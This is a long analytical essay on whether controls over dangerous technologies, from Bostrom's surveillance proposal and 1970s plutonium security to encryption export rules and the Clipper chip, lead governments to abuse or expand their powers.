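# Whether governing dangerous technologies empowers the governors: lessons from surveillance and export controls

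## The worry, the terms and how to test the claim

Governments restrict technologies that could cause large-scale harm. They license the firms that handle plutonium, inspect chemical plants, limit foreign sales of some computer chips and check the backgrounds of laboratory staff. A control regime consists of the laws behind such a restriction, the agencies that apply them and the technical systems those agencies use, such as container seals and databases of buyers. Some writers on catastrophic risk want far stronger control regimes.

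The powers used to govern dangerous technologies can be dangerous too. An agency that can find one bomb-maker among millions of people can also find a journalist's source, and an office that can stop any shipment can demand payment to release it. *State Capacity of Secret Surveillance*, an article in the *Eastern Economic Journal*, argues that more surveillance capacity helps a state respond to threats that citizens pose to one another but also weakens society's check on authoritarian moves, even in a country with a thriving civil society.

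### Bostrom's case for strong control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an influential argument for strong control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. His example is nuclear fission. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and as far as anyone knows only states have ever had one. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, no ban on physics research would have kept the secret for long, no government could have collected all the glass, and someone would have built a bomb.

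The hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to settle disputes between states over vital interests. Motives also vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

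Bostrom turns to policing because gentler measures fall short. Restricting access to materials works for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind punishment, and reducing the number of such people helps less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many willing destroyers a given invention would need for a catastrophe, so Bostrom spreads his guess evenly across powers of ten. Halving the number of willing destroyers lowers it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the guess spans four powers of ten, this removes roughly 0.3/4 of the risk, or 7.5 per cent, the middle of the 5 to 10 per cent range that Bostrom finds plausible. The remaining option is surveillance close enough for police to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. For dangers that arise between states, he adds strong global governance.

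Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a "freedom tag" that everybody wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to software that classifies what the wearer is doing. When something looks suspicious, an officer in a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer, or send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person a year, everyone in the world could be monitored continuously for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 figure is a supposition about falling prices for cameras, data and computing, not an estimate of a tag's cost in 2019.

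Bostrom sets most objections aside as already familiar, but the ones he lists are serious. Despots could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on every part of life. He accepts that building the system in advance and leaving it switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", creates a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on. Safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system runs and showing each official only what a decision requires. He leaves open whether these would work in practice.

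His argument also justifies using the tag only to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But a tag that can recognise bomb-making can also recognise a political meeting, and the argument gives no assurance that its operators would look only for bomb-making.

### Caplan and Kemp on the dangers of the cure

The economist Bryan Caplan had made the opposing case eleven years earlier, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, despite famine and terror. Their regimes softened under successors who had lost faith in the system, mainly, in Caplan's view, because they could see richer and freer countries abroad. Caplan warns that overblown fear of doomsday could become the rationale for creating a world government. If that government then decayed into totalitarian rule, there would be no outside countries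 whose example could correct it.

Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government emerges within a thousand years and lasts a thousand more. His figure drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he puts the chance at 3 per cent if parents stay free to use it as they like and 10 per cent if government regulates it extensively. He admits that these are guesses, and they rest on very few observations, since he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. In a post for Econlib (2008), he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

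Caplan concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He also doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because the later Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. His chapter is therefore a stronger argument against the world government that would compel every country to issue the freedom tag than against the tag itself.

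Luke Kemp, who researches existential risk at Cambridge, wrote *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) during the Covid-19 pandemic. The paper looks at effects over months and years. Kemp's "stomp reflex" is the habit governments have, in an emergency, of giving more power to those at the top and curtailing the freedom and voice of everyone else. Leaders expect the public to panic, although disaster researchers have found that it rarely does, and then panic themselves. Intelligence agencies and companies that trade in personal data gain from the new powers and have no reason to give them back. During the pandemic, 22 countries flew surveillance drones to catch rule-breakers and 28 censored the internet. Yet a review of 20 kinds of Covid measure, cited by Kemp, ranked surveillance and police and army intervention among the seven least effective.

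Kemp credits lockdowns with saving millions of lives and argues that governments can impose them openly and democratically. He also notes that countries that already suppressed their press tended to use the virus to suppress it further, so some of what looks like the effect of an emergency reflects the character of the government that declared it. Counting drones and decrees cannot separate the two, though statistical studies of emergency powers try to. Kemp's claim can still be tested, because fifty years of cases provide some evidence about how officials behave during and after a crisis, though almost none about Caplan's thousand-year government.

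### The rival thesis

Another view is that arbitrary power grows where there are no clear, published rules. Somebody always decides who gets a dangerous technology. Where no law applies, the company that owns it decides, and it answers to customers and investors. When something then goes wrong, an official steps in using whatever old statute is available. On this view, a clear, published rule binds the company, and it also binds the official, because a court, a rival firm or a newspaper can check the official's decision against the text.

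Kemp himself gives a good example. The Roman Senate appointed dictators 95 times over some 300 years, usually to deal with one specific problem such as an approaching army. A dictator had complete control of the military, but the Senate kept control of the budget, the post lasted six months at most, and dictators faced social pressure to finish and retire early. These limits lasted a long time and abuse was rare, but they eventually failed, and Kemp treats the misuse of the office as a mark of the Republic's descent into Empire.

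Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because it could pre-empt a cruder one begun in a crisis. He gives no historical evidence for this, but his thought experiment suggests why it might be true. He expects that after home-made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Few legislatures would draft careful safeguards under that kind of public pressure.

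A milder version of the same problem arose in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two AI models made by Anthropic. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Brian Egan, a former White House and State Department lawyer, described the step as "unprecedented". Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response to concerns about one of the models. A defender of the rival thesis can accept both complaints. A firm released a powerful system on its own judgement, officials disliked that judgement, and they used export controls in a way nobody had before.

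Controls can also achieve a good deal. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls that President Kennedy feared there would be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired the weapons, one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal, and no country has used them in war since 1945. Vermeer does not call this an unqualified success, because the American programme to share peaceful nuclear technology probably sped up the spread of weapons. The number of nuclear states also doesn't show how much of the restraint came from treaties and inspectors and how much from cost or alliances. But if even part of it came from treaties and inspectors, the controls achieved something very valuable.

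The weak point of the rival thesis is that a clear rule can still grant too much power. Kemp observes that many British counter-terrorism acts were ordinary legislation but went further than most emergency powers, and the US Congress widened surveillance in the Patriot Act of 2001. A legislature that grants such powers may also become complicit in their use. So the thesis is plausible only for rules that set real limits, such as a narrow purpose, an end date and approval from outside the agency.

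In that form, the rival thesis predicts that abuse will cluster where power is secret, discretionary or improvised, and that even very intrusive regimes will stay within bounds when their rules are tight. If Kemp is right about the reflex, abuse should instead grow with the size of the power, largely regardless of the statute.

### Drift and its three kinds

To compare cases one needs a word that does not prejudge them. Drift is the use of a control regime for ends, or against people, outside its stated purpose. It takes three forms:

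- Reuse applies data or powers gathered for one purpose to another. Police who searched an infection-tracing log for witnesses to a burglary would be reusing it.
- Leverage uses the power to grant or refuse permission to obtain something unrelated to the danger, as when an official holds up a chip maker's licence until the firm drops a lawsuit.
- Entrenchment makes a temporary, secret or discretionary power lasting and hard to challenge. In February 2020 the United States had 32 national emergencies in force, by Kemp's count, and the oldest was 39 years old.

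Drift is not always wrong, since the burglary is a real crime. A regime can also do wrong without drifting, by treating people harshly while sticking exactly to its purpose.

### Licences and export controls

Much of the evidence concerns export controls, which are rules that require government permission before goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or people. A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military or criminal uses. For example, a fermenter that grows vaccine can also grow a pathogen. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use items. According to official guidance reproduced by the ship insurer Steamship Mutual, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its user and its intended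 use.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a visiting Brazilian colleague has exported it to Brazil. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalised US citizens or permanent residents.

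Controls that apply to people in this way can affect both a company's staff and its customers. The June 2026 order covered foreign nationals on American soil, including those employed by Anthropic, as Chen noted in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026). Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for every customer, American or not, to comply, and they stayed off until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

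In an is-informed letter, the department privately tells one company or university that it now needs a licence for particular items, customers or activities. BIS (2024) contrasts these letters, which bind only their recipients, with its public lists of foreign parties, which bind every exporter. A recipient who ignores a letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as anyone who breaks a published rule. The letters are quick and can cover goods that no published control yet mentions. In 2022 chip companies received them before the formal rule on sales to China appeared. *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) quotes a lawyer at a defence-industry conference who complained that the items in such letters are not on the control list and that the treatment is unequal.

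The letters also show why drift can be hard to prove. The guidance lets BIS act on weapons of mass destruction, military end uses and "other activities contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy interests". That last category is so broad that very little a government might want falls clearly outside it.

### Five questions for each case

The same five questions make very different regimes comparable:

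1. What purpose did the government state when it took the power? The text of the law or treaty is better evidence here than anyone's later account of it.
2. What did officials later use the power for, and against whom?
3. Who authorised the later use? A legislature that widens a law in open debate is in a different position from an official who reinterprets it in secret.
4. What stopped the new use, if anything did? It might be a judge, a leak, a technical design that never collected the data, or a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
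5. What did the control achieve against the original danger?

The fifth question is the hardest to answer, because success consists of attacks and accidents that never happened. A history of scandals leaves this question out, which makes every intrusive regime seem to do more harm than good.

Famous abuses are over-represented in any list of this sort because scandals produce hearings, lawsuits and declassified files, while an office that refuses the right shipments for forty years produces only routine records. Secrecy has the opposite effect, since it keeps some abuses from coming to light, and nobody knows the size of either error. A fair comparison therefore has to include regimes that kept to their purpose as well as those that did not. Even then, a dozen or so chosen cases cannot show how often regimes drift from their purpose. They are better evidence of how drift happens and what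 has blocked it.

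## Plutonium and nuclear secrets

The United States first tried to control nuclear weapons by controlling what people knew. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and defined a class of information called restricted data, which covered everything about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of their explosive material and the use of that material for power, unless the Commission chose to release it. Such information was restricted automatically, without an official having to classify it. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a weapon design at home had created a state secret, and lawyers came to call such knowledge "born secret". The Act also tied jobs to loyalty by requiring the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people before they could see restricted data.

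In 1979 the government sued under the secrecy rule to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a journalist without a security clearance who had pieced the design together from public documents and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, which American courts almost never do. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter covering much of the same ground, the government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article. No appeal court ever ruled on whether the state may suppress an idea that a citizen has worked out from open sources. Officials had also been careless with such secrets. The energy reporter Stuart Diamond (1981) recounts in *Nuclear Power and the Security Imperative* that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory mistakenly put more than 100 classified documents, some of them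 about thermonuclear weapons, on the shelves of its public library.

The case against Morland's article was heavy-handed, but it served the purpose for which Congress had passed the Act, whereas the AEC's silence about fallout did not. By 1965 medical tests had found raised levels of leukaemia in two Utah communities. A senior AEC official warned that further studies could bring "adverse public reaction, lawsuits" and trouble for the Nevada test site, and the Commission suppressed the findings and ended the research. For more than seven years federal officials also withheld a 1964 estimate that a major reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. Neither finding would have helped anyone build a bomb. Diamond blames a staff trained to keep secrets, and he does not show that officials invoked the restricted-data rules in either case. Secrecy seems to have spread beyond its original purpose more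 through habit than because of the statute.

### Why thieves could take plutonium but not spent fuel

The wider argument about liberty began in August 1974, when the AEC published a draft environmental statement in favour of letting power companies use plutonium as fuel. Ordinary reactor fuel is uranium with only 3 or 4 per cent uranium-235, the readily fissile kind, and a bomb needs a higher share. While the reactor runs, some of the other uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. *The Plutonium Decision* (Speth, Tamplin and Cochran, 1974), a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that a large reactor produces 200 to 250 kg of plutonium a year.

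This plutonium leaves the reactor inside spent fuel, mixed with fission products such as caesium-137. Their radiation is so penetrating that handlers need massive lead containers, and a thief without one would risk a fatal dose. A reprocessing plant removes that protection by chemically separating the plutonium. Separated plutonium mainly emits alpha particles, which even thin packaging stops. It is deadly if inhaled, but one person or a small group can carry it in airtight containers and work on it long enough to make a weapon. Recycling would also require transporting it by road, first from the reprocessing plant to a fuel factory and then, mixed with uranium, to reactors across the country.

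The AEC's main defence was bookkeeping. Plants measured what came in and went out, and the difference was called "material unaccounted for". Because no measurement is exact, the AEC tolerated an error of 0.5 per cent for plutonium.

Suppose a plant handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year from twenty large reactors that each produce 250 kg. A tolerance of 0.5 per cent would be 25 kg. In *The Non-State Adversary* (1977), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reported that critics assumed 20 pounds, or about 9 kg, would make a bomb. On that assumption, the tolerance is nearly three bombs' worth a year. An employee who took 100 grams on each of 250 working days would remove the whole 25 kg, with enough for a first bomb after about 90 of them. The example ignores guards and searches at the gate. More frequent stocktaking would help if the measurement errors were random, because they would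 partly cancel out, but not if an instrument was always wrong in the same direction.

Some real plants lost track of much more than 0.5 per cent of their material. According to Speth and colleagues, one Pennsylvania company lost track of 6 per cent of the weapons-grade material it handled over several years, about 100 kg. Government auditors visited three plants and found that in some cases an intruder with simple tools could reach portable quantities in under a minute. AEC inspectors had given the same plants good marks.

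### Ayres's argument

Russel Ayres (1975), in *Policing Plutonium*, an article in a Harvard civil-liberties law review, argued that this weakness would force the state to watch people. He began with employees. If the accounts cannot reveal someone who steals plutonium slowly, the state has to judge which employees might steal it. In 1974 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the AEC could reserve work with plutonium for people whose "character, associations, and loyalty" it had investigated. These words had long been used for people with access to secrets, and they now applied to anyone who handled the material, including lorry drivers who knew no secrets.

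Ayres expected judges to let the AEC vet workers almost as the army does, because a mistake in a worker's favour could kill thousands of people. He also doubted that vetting would work, because a determined infiltrator would try to look innocent and an honest employee might change after being hired.

The Rosenbaum Report, written by consultants to the AEC, recommended planning for an attack by fifteen highly trained men, up to three of them insiders. It called for early intelligence, above all through "infiltration of the groups themselves". American courts placed almost no limits on informers. Wiretaps usually needed a warrant, but judges refused none of 816 applications in 1971 and five of 860 in 1972. A president might not need a warrant if foreign relations were at stake. One court had allowed warrantless taps on the Jewish Defense League on these grounds, because the domestic group's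 protests had provoked Soviet threats against Americans in Moscow. An appeals court rejected that reasoning later in 1975, so on this point the courts limited wiretapping more than Ayres had feared.

If someone stole plutonium, police would have to search buildings for it, because well-wrapped plutonium is about as hard to find as gold or heroin. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to name the particular place to be searched. But in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court had allowed housing inspectors to get warrants for whole areas, by weighing the public need against the intrusion. Ayres saw that almost any search would pass this test if the alternative was a nuclear explosion.

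If the thief announced a bomb, the last step was martial law. Soldiers might impose curfews, detain people who got in the way and try them in military courts. The Supreme Court had ruled after the Civil War that the army may not try civilians where the ordinary courts are open. But Ayres thought no judge would restrain a president in the first hours of a nuclear threat, though courts might award damages or free prisoners later. He wanted Congress to guarantee that federal judges could review military convictions in full once the emergency was over.

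Ayres concluded that the only good time to object is before the technology is licensed. Once plutonium is in circulation, each new government power seems reasonable, because refusing it might lead to a city's destruction. He argued that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which makes federal agencies describe the effects of major projects on "the human environment", already required a study of the effects on civil liberties. He admitted that this reading was novel, and if it failed, he wanted Congress to prohibit licences until the AEC had produced such a study.

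### Barton, Flowers and the replies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, commissioned a study of the same problem from the Stanford law professor John Barton. As Diamond summarises it, Barton's 1975 paper described a response to nuclear theft in which troops would occupy whole regions and search house to house without warrants, and the authorities might detain dissidents to keep anyone who could build a bomb away from the material.

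In Britain, a similar warning came from Sir Brian Flowers, a nuclear physicist who supported nuclear power and chaired the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. *Nuclear Power and the Environment* (Flowers, 1976) concluded that a security force for a "plutonium economy" would have to act preventively, by infiltrating dangerous organisations and monitoring nuclear employees and members of the public. It would also need powers to search and to clear whole areas. Flowers was concerned about what might happen "within the next fifty years", or by 2026. He found it remarkable that he had seen no unease about this in any official document. In May 1977 the government responded in Parliament, promising to consider security when plants were designed, partly to minimise the need for measures that might threaten civil liberties (Hansard, 1977).

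Such designs included putting reprocessing plants and fuel factories on one site, so that pure plutonium never travelled, and "spiking" the plutonium with strongly radioactive material to make it dangerous to steal. Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wanted reactors on the same sites too, in "nuclear parks". These ideas cost money, and spiking made the fuel harder for honest workers to handle. But they reduced the need for informers, which better police training would not have done.

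Defenders of plutonium thought the danger to liberty was exaggerated. OTA reported their argument that nobody had to take a job in the industry and that the country already vetted people for similar work. Early projections put the number of plutonium workers in 2020 at more than a million. By 1977 the official estimate for 2000 was at most 20,000 jobs needing clearance, 13,000 of them with full investigations, in which agents question neighbours and former employers. These points answer part of Ayres's argument, but they don't address searches after a theft, which would affect a city's residents however few people the industry employed.

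Others would accept a slightly higher risk of theft in exchange for firm legal limits on vetting and surveillance. OTA doubted that the public would keep supporting those limits after a serious incident. This question is central because Ayres's case for rejecting plutonium in advance is strong only if legal limits would be weakened under pressure.

### What companies and officials did

Some of the vetting had already gone wrong when Ayres wrote. At Kerr-McGee's nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma, workers had to take lie-detector tests, and those who refused were moved to menial jobs. Examiners asked whether they had ever talked to reporters, belonged to the union, taken part in "anti-nuclear activities" or had an affair with a colleague. Union membership may well identify someone who complains about safety, but it is no sign that someone wants to steal plutonium. In comments that Speth and colleagues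 reprint, the company had objected that the AEC's proposed rules against theft and sabotage went far beyond any public need.

Karen Silkwood, a worker at the plant who reportedly had evidence of safety violations, died in a car crash in November 1974 on her way to meet a *New York Times* reporter. An FBI informant later testified about her to a congressional committee. Jay Peterzell (1981) said in *Response*, a talk at a New York University conference, that the informant had since revealed that her aim was to turn attention from the plant's safety to Silkwood's character.

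Official vetting also covered much that had no plausible link to theft. In *Response*, another talk at the conference, John Shattuck (1981) of the American Civil Liberties Union described the criteria then in force for private nuclear workers, which excluded homosexuals, people who had held communist or fascist beliefs without later rejecting them, and people with close relatives in hostile countries. The government had long applied such tests to those with access to its most sensitive secrets, but Shattuck objected to their spread across an entire private industry.

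Peterzell, who worked at the Center for National Security Studies, a research group in Washington, made the best count of surveillance outside the plants. He found 31 cases from 1973 onwards in which utilities or police had photographed anti-nuclear groups or noted their number plates, and 14 cases of infiltration. He also counted 18 attempts to disrupt groups, through provocateurs or damaging stories given to the press, and four proven or alleged wiretaps. In California, a police infiltrator urged one group to adopt violent tactics and tried to bring a weapon to a demonstration.

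Private bodies were responsible for more than 40 per cent of the incidents, and federal agencies for few. Georgia Power had a unit of nine investigators with a budget of $750,000. One investigator said the unit targeted anybody who might oppose the company, including people who objected to higher electricity prices. Peterzell suggested that post-Watergate rules had restrained federal agents to some extent, whereas most private spying was legal. This supports the view that abuse grows where no clear rule applies. However, the count includes only documented cases, and federal agencies may have been better at hiding theirs.

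Peterzell left open whether nuclear power needs this kind of surveillance or whether police and companies spy on any large protest movement. In the conference's *Discussion* (1981), Gerald Charnoff complained that the speakers had maligned whole groups, from utilities to the FBI, by lumping very different conduct together. His complaint had merit, since crowd control by local police is very different from provocation.

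Nuclear security rules sometimes served as an excuse for seeking wider powers. In 1975 Virginia's electricity company asked the state legislature for its own police, with power to arrest people anywhere in the state and access to confidential records. *Nukes and Civil Liberties* (1977), an article in the radical newspaper Fifth Estate, reports that the company's security chief said AEC security standards made this necessary. The legislature granted powers of arrest only on company property, but the company also obtained a promise of official help with inquiries about local agitators. The article also quotes the research firm Mitre advising the NRC to get in-depth information from intelligence agencies about "terrorist and other threatening groups", where "threatening" was vague enough to include protesters.

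Armed protection also grew. In February 1977 the NRC ordered reactor owners to prepare for attacks by several trained terrorists with automatic weapons, and *Tougher security at N-plants* (1977), a news report, described guards authorized to shoot to kill. In *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, Barton (1981) found the written rules more cautious. Guards could use deadly force only to defend themselves or others, but they were to stand between an intruder and the protected area, so that an attacker would have to threaten them first. The US government had never created the federal plutonium police that civil libertarians feared. Britain did have a nuclear police force, and it grew from 400 to 600 officers between 1976 and 1979. Diamond notes that it was the only British force with automatic weapons and that its chief answered to no elected assembly.

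The most famous case against an individual was that of Klaus Traube, a senior manager at the firm developing West Germany's fast breeder reactor, which was to run on plutonium. The domestic intelligence service learnt that he knew people connected with left-wing terrorists. Its agents broke into his home and planted a microphone, and he lost his job because the service warned his employer about him. They found no plot, and the government cleared him after *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation. Robert Jungk's book *Der Atomstaat* ("The Atomic State"), published in English as *The New Tyranny*, gave the wider fear a name. Traube's case involved little drift, since the agents were looking for the danger they existed to prevent. They abused their power by acting in secret, on a thin suspicion, with no judge to stop them.

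### Giving up the technology instead

In April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, mainly to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor built with Canadian help, and Flowers had pointed out that international inspectors could work only with a government's consent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had agreed to assess safeguards separately before deciding on the wide use of plutonium fuel, which was part of the procedure Ayres wanted. But his argument probably did not decide the outcome. OTA judged that concern for civil liberties mostly reinforced what people already thought about nuclear power. President Reagan lifted the restriction in 1981, but no company opened a commercial reprocessing plant.

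Forgoing plutonium cost little because demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected, interest rates rose, and uranium remained affordable. A country would find it much harder to give up a technology that its economy depended on. The decision did not end the policing of nuclear power. In March 1977 the NRC proposed full investigations for 4,000 reactor employees and lighter checks for 2,000 more, mainly to prevent sabotage. The utilities that spied on protesters ran ordinary uranium reactors.

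Looking back in 1981, Barton thought the most likely emergency was now a terrorist with material from a military programme or from abroad. He still expected courts to allow a mass search without individual warrants. He preferred that they openly acknowledge making an exception, and he wanted them to exclude any evidence of other crimes it turned up. Otherwise police could use a nuclear alarm to look for drugs. Judges had already failed to exclude such evidence when it came from airport searches meant to stop hijackers.

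France and Britain offer a better test of the prediction, because both built large reprocessing industries. France still separates plutonium at La Hague and trucks it across the country to a fuel factory. Britain reprocessed fuel at Sellafield until 2022 and holds about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium. Armed police and strict vetting became permanent in both countries, as Ayres and Flowers expected. Neither country has searched a city for stolen plutonium or declared martial law over it. Spying on opponents did occur. In 2011 a French court fined the state-controlled utility EDF €1.5 million over the hacking of a Greenpeace campaigner's computer, though an appeal court cleared the company in 2013. The hacking had no evident connection with plutonium and closely resembles what American utilities did in the 1970s.

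Ayres predicted mass searches only after a theft, and no group is known to have stolen enough civil plutonium for a bomb, so the absence of such searches does not refute him. It is also unclear how much credit the safeguards deserve. Between 1969 and 1975 the AEC, and then the federal energy research agency that took over its other work, recorded 288 threats or violent incidents at American nuclear sites and offices, including 240 bomb threats. OTA, which thought the list incomplete, found no evidence that any terrorist or criminal group had tried to acquire material for a weapon, perhaps because the guards deterred them or because few wanted to try.

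The United States has partly reversed its decision. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to offer surplus weapons plutonium to companies as fuel for new kinds of reactor and to study reprocessing, and the department invited applications that October. Members of Congress who objected warned mainly about weapons proliferation, as Carter had. The amount on offer is about 20 tonnes, far less than the 1,700 tons that Speth and colleagues thought the industry might recover by 2000, so a few guarded sites might be enough to handle it. Even so, one theft would raise the same questions about searches and detention, and Congress could answer them more calmly before any theft.

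## Encryption export controls and wiretap access

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For decades after the Second World War its main users were armies and embassies, and US law classed strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. To sell it abroad, a company needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. Americans could legally buy and use any encryption at home, but in practice the export rule limited the strength of the encryption in much of their software. By the early 1990s some officials wanted to limit encryption at home too, so that police wiretaps would keep working.

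*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, concluded that the export controls were meant both to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world and to give the government a tool for "monitoring and influencing the commercial development of cryptography". A firm seeking a licence had to show officials in detail how its product worked, and their decision affected what it went on to sell.

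### Why Americans bought weak software

In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry that companies could export mass-market programs under the Commerce Department's lighter rules if the programs' keys were only 40 bits long. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion, and an eavesdropper can try them all. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with one $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes 1.1 trillion / 830,000 = 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days, and the student found the right one after eight days.

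A 56-bit key, the length used in the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 16 more bits, and each extra bit doubles the work. The same computer would have needed 2^16, or 65,536, times as long, which is about 2,750 years. In 1996 the longer key put a message out of reach of students and most criminals, but it could not keep out a rich attacker. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try every DES key in about nine days.

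The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. The same conditions set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key when they connect. (Public keys have to be much longer because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts to break them.) The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter rather than in the official register of regulations, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

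American technology firms made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second version of a program with longer keys cost them little, but marketing and supporting both was much more expensive, so many firms sold the exportable version to everybody. Microsoft planned to ship its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace with some effort. Netscape sold a strong version of its web browser in American shops, but it had to weaken the free version because foreigners could download it, and far more Americans used the free one. The committee concluded that the controls had reduced the strength of encryption in many products sold in the United States.

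The process also gave officials a great deal of unchecked power. They could refuse a munitions licence on very general grounds and keep the reasons classified, and companies could not appeal to an independent body. Some companies spoke to the committee only in confidence because they feared that open criticism would count against their next application, although the committee gave no example of such retaliation.

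One example of leverage involved an American bank that wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human-rights record, until a Swiss firm won the contract. The encryption was meant to protect the bank's own messages, and it fell under the sanctions on China only because it was on the munitions list.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T finished testing a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. FBI agents listening to such a call would have heard only noise. In April 1993 the White House announced a substitute, the Clipper chip, which offered stronger encryption than DES but let the government decrypt calls. Its cipher, Skipjack, was an NSA design with an 80-bit key, and the NSA kept the workings secret. Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes the chip as a tamper-resistant replacement for ordinary DES chips.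 It worked as follows:

1. Each chip carried a serial number and its own secret unit key. The government split a copy of the unit key into two parts, neither of any use alone, and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to an office in the Treasury.
2. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a fresh session key, and the chips used it to encrypt the conversation.
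3. Each chip also sent a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the chip's serial number, the session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors and tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips.
4. Police with a wiretap order would record the call, use the family key to read the serial number, and request both parts of that chip's unit key. With those they could recover the session key and then the conversation.

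A chip would not decrypt a call unless it received a valid block. However, the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could only check the block's checksum and could not verify that the block really contained the session key. Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked this out by experimenting on the hardware, as Metzger (1994) noted.

A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 passes. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that a user could have a computer generate random blocks until one passed. The other chip would accept it, the encryption would work at full strength, and police would recover nothing. The search took too long for a live phone call but was practical for e-mail. The flaw defeated the chip's purpose by letting criminals use the government's cipher without giving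 the government access, though it didn't help anyone eavesdrop.

In *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), NIST replied that the design still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications without blocking lawful wiretaps. It added that most Americans had minimal privacy on the phone and that private use of the chip was strictly voluntary. The chip failed commercially because few private customers wanted a phone to which the government held the key, and foreign customers had even less reason to buy one.

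### Evidence that officials wanted to protect wiretaps at home

Government files that campaigners obtained under the Freedom of Information Act cast doubt on how long the scheme would have stayed voluntary. In February 1993, two months before the announcement, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department sent the National Security Council a briefing on encryption. They wrote that technical solutions "will only work if they are incorporated into *all* encryption products" (reposted in McCullagh, 1997). The privacy group EPIC, which published the files in 1995, pointed out that this contradicted the administration's public assurances. In *A bit more on Clipper from FOIA*, the activist John Gilmore, posting as gnu (1993), quoted a Defense Department memo from April 1993. According to the memo, law-enforcement and national-security agencies proposed that cryptography with a "trapdoor" be "made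 available and required".

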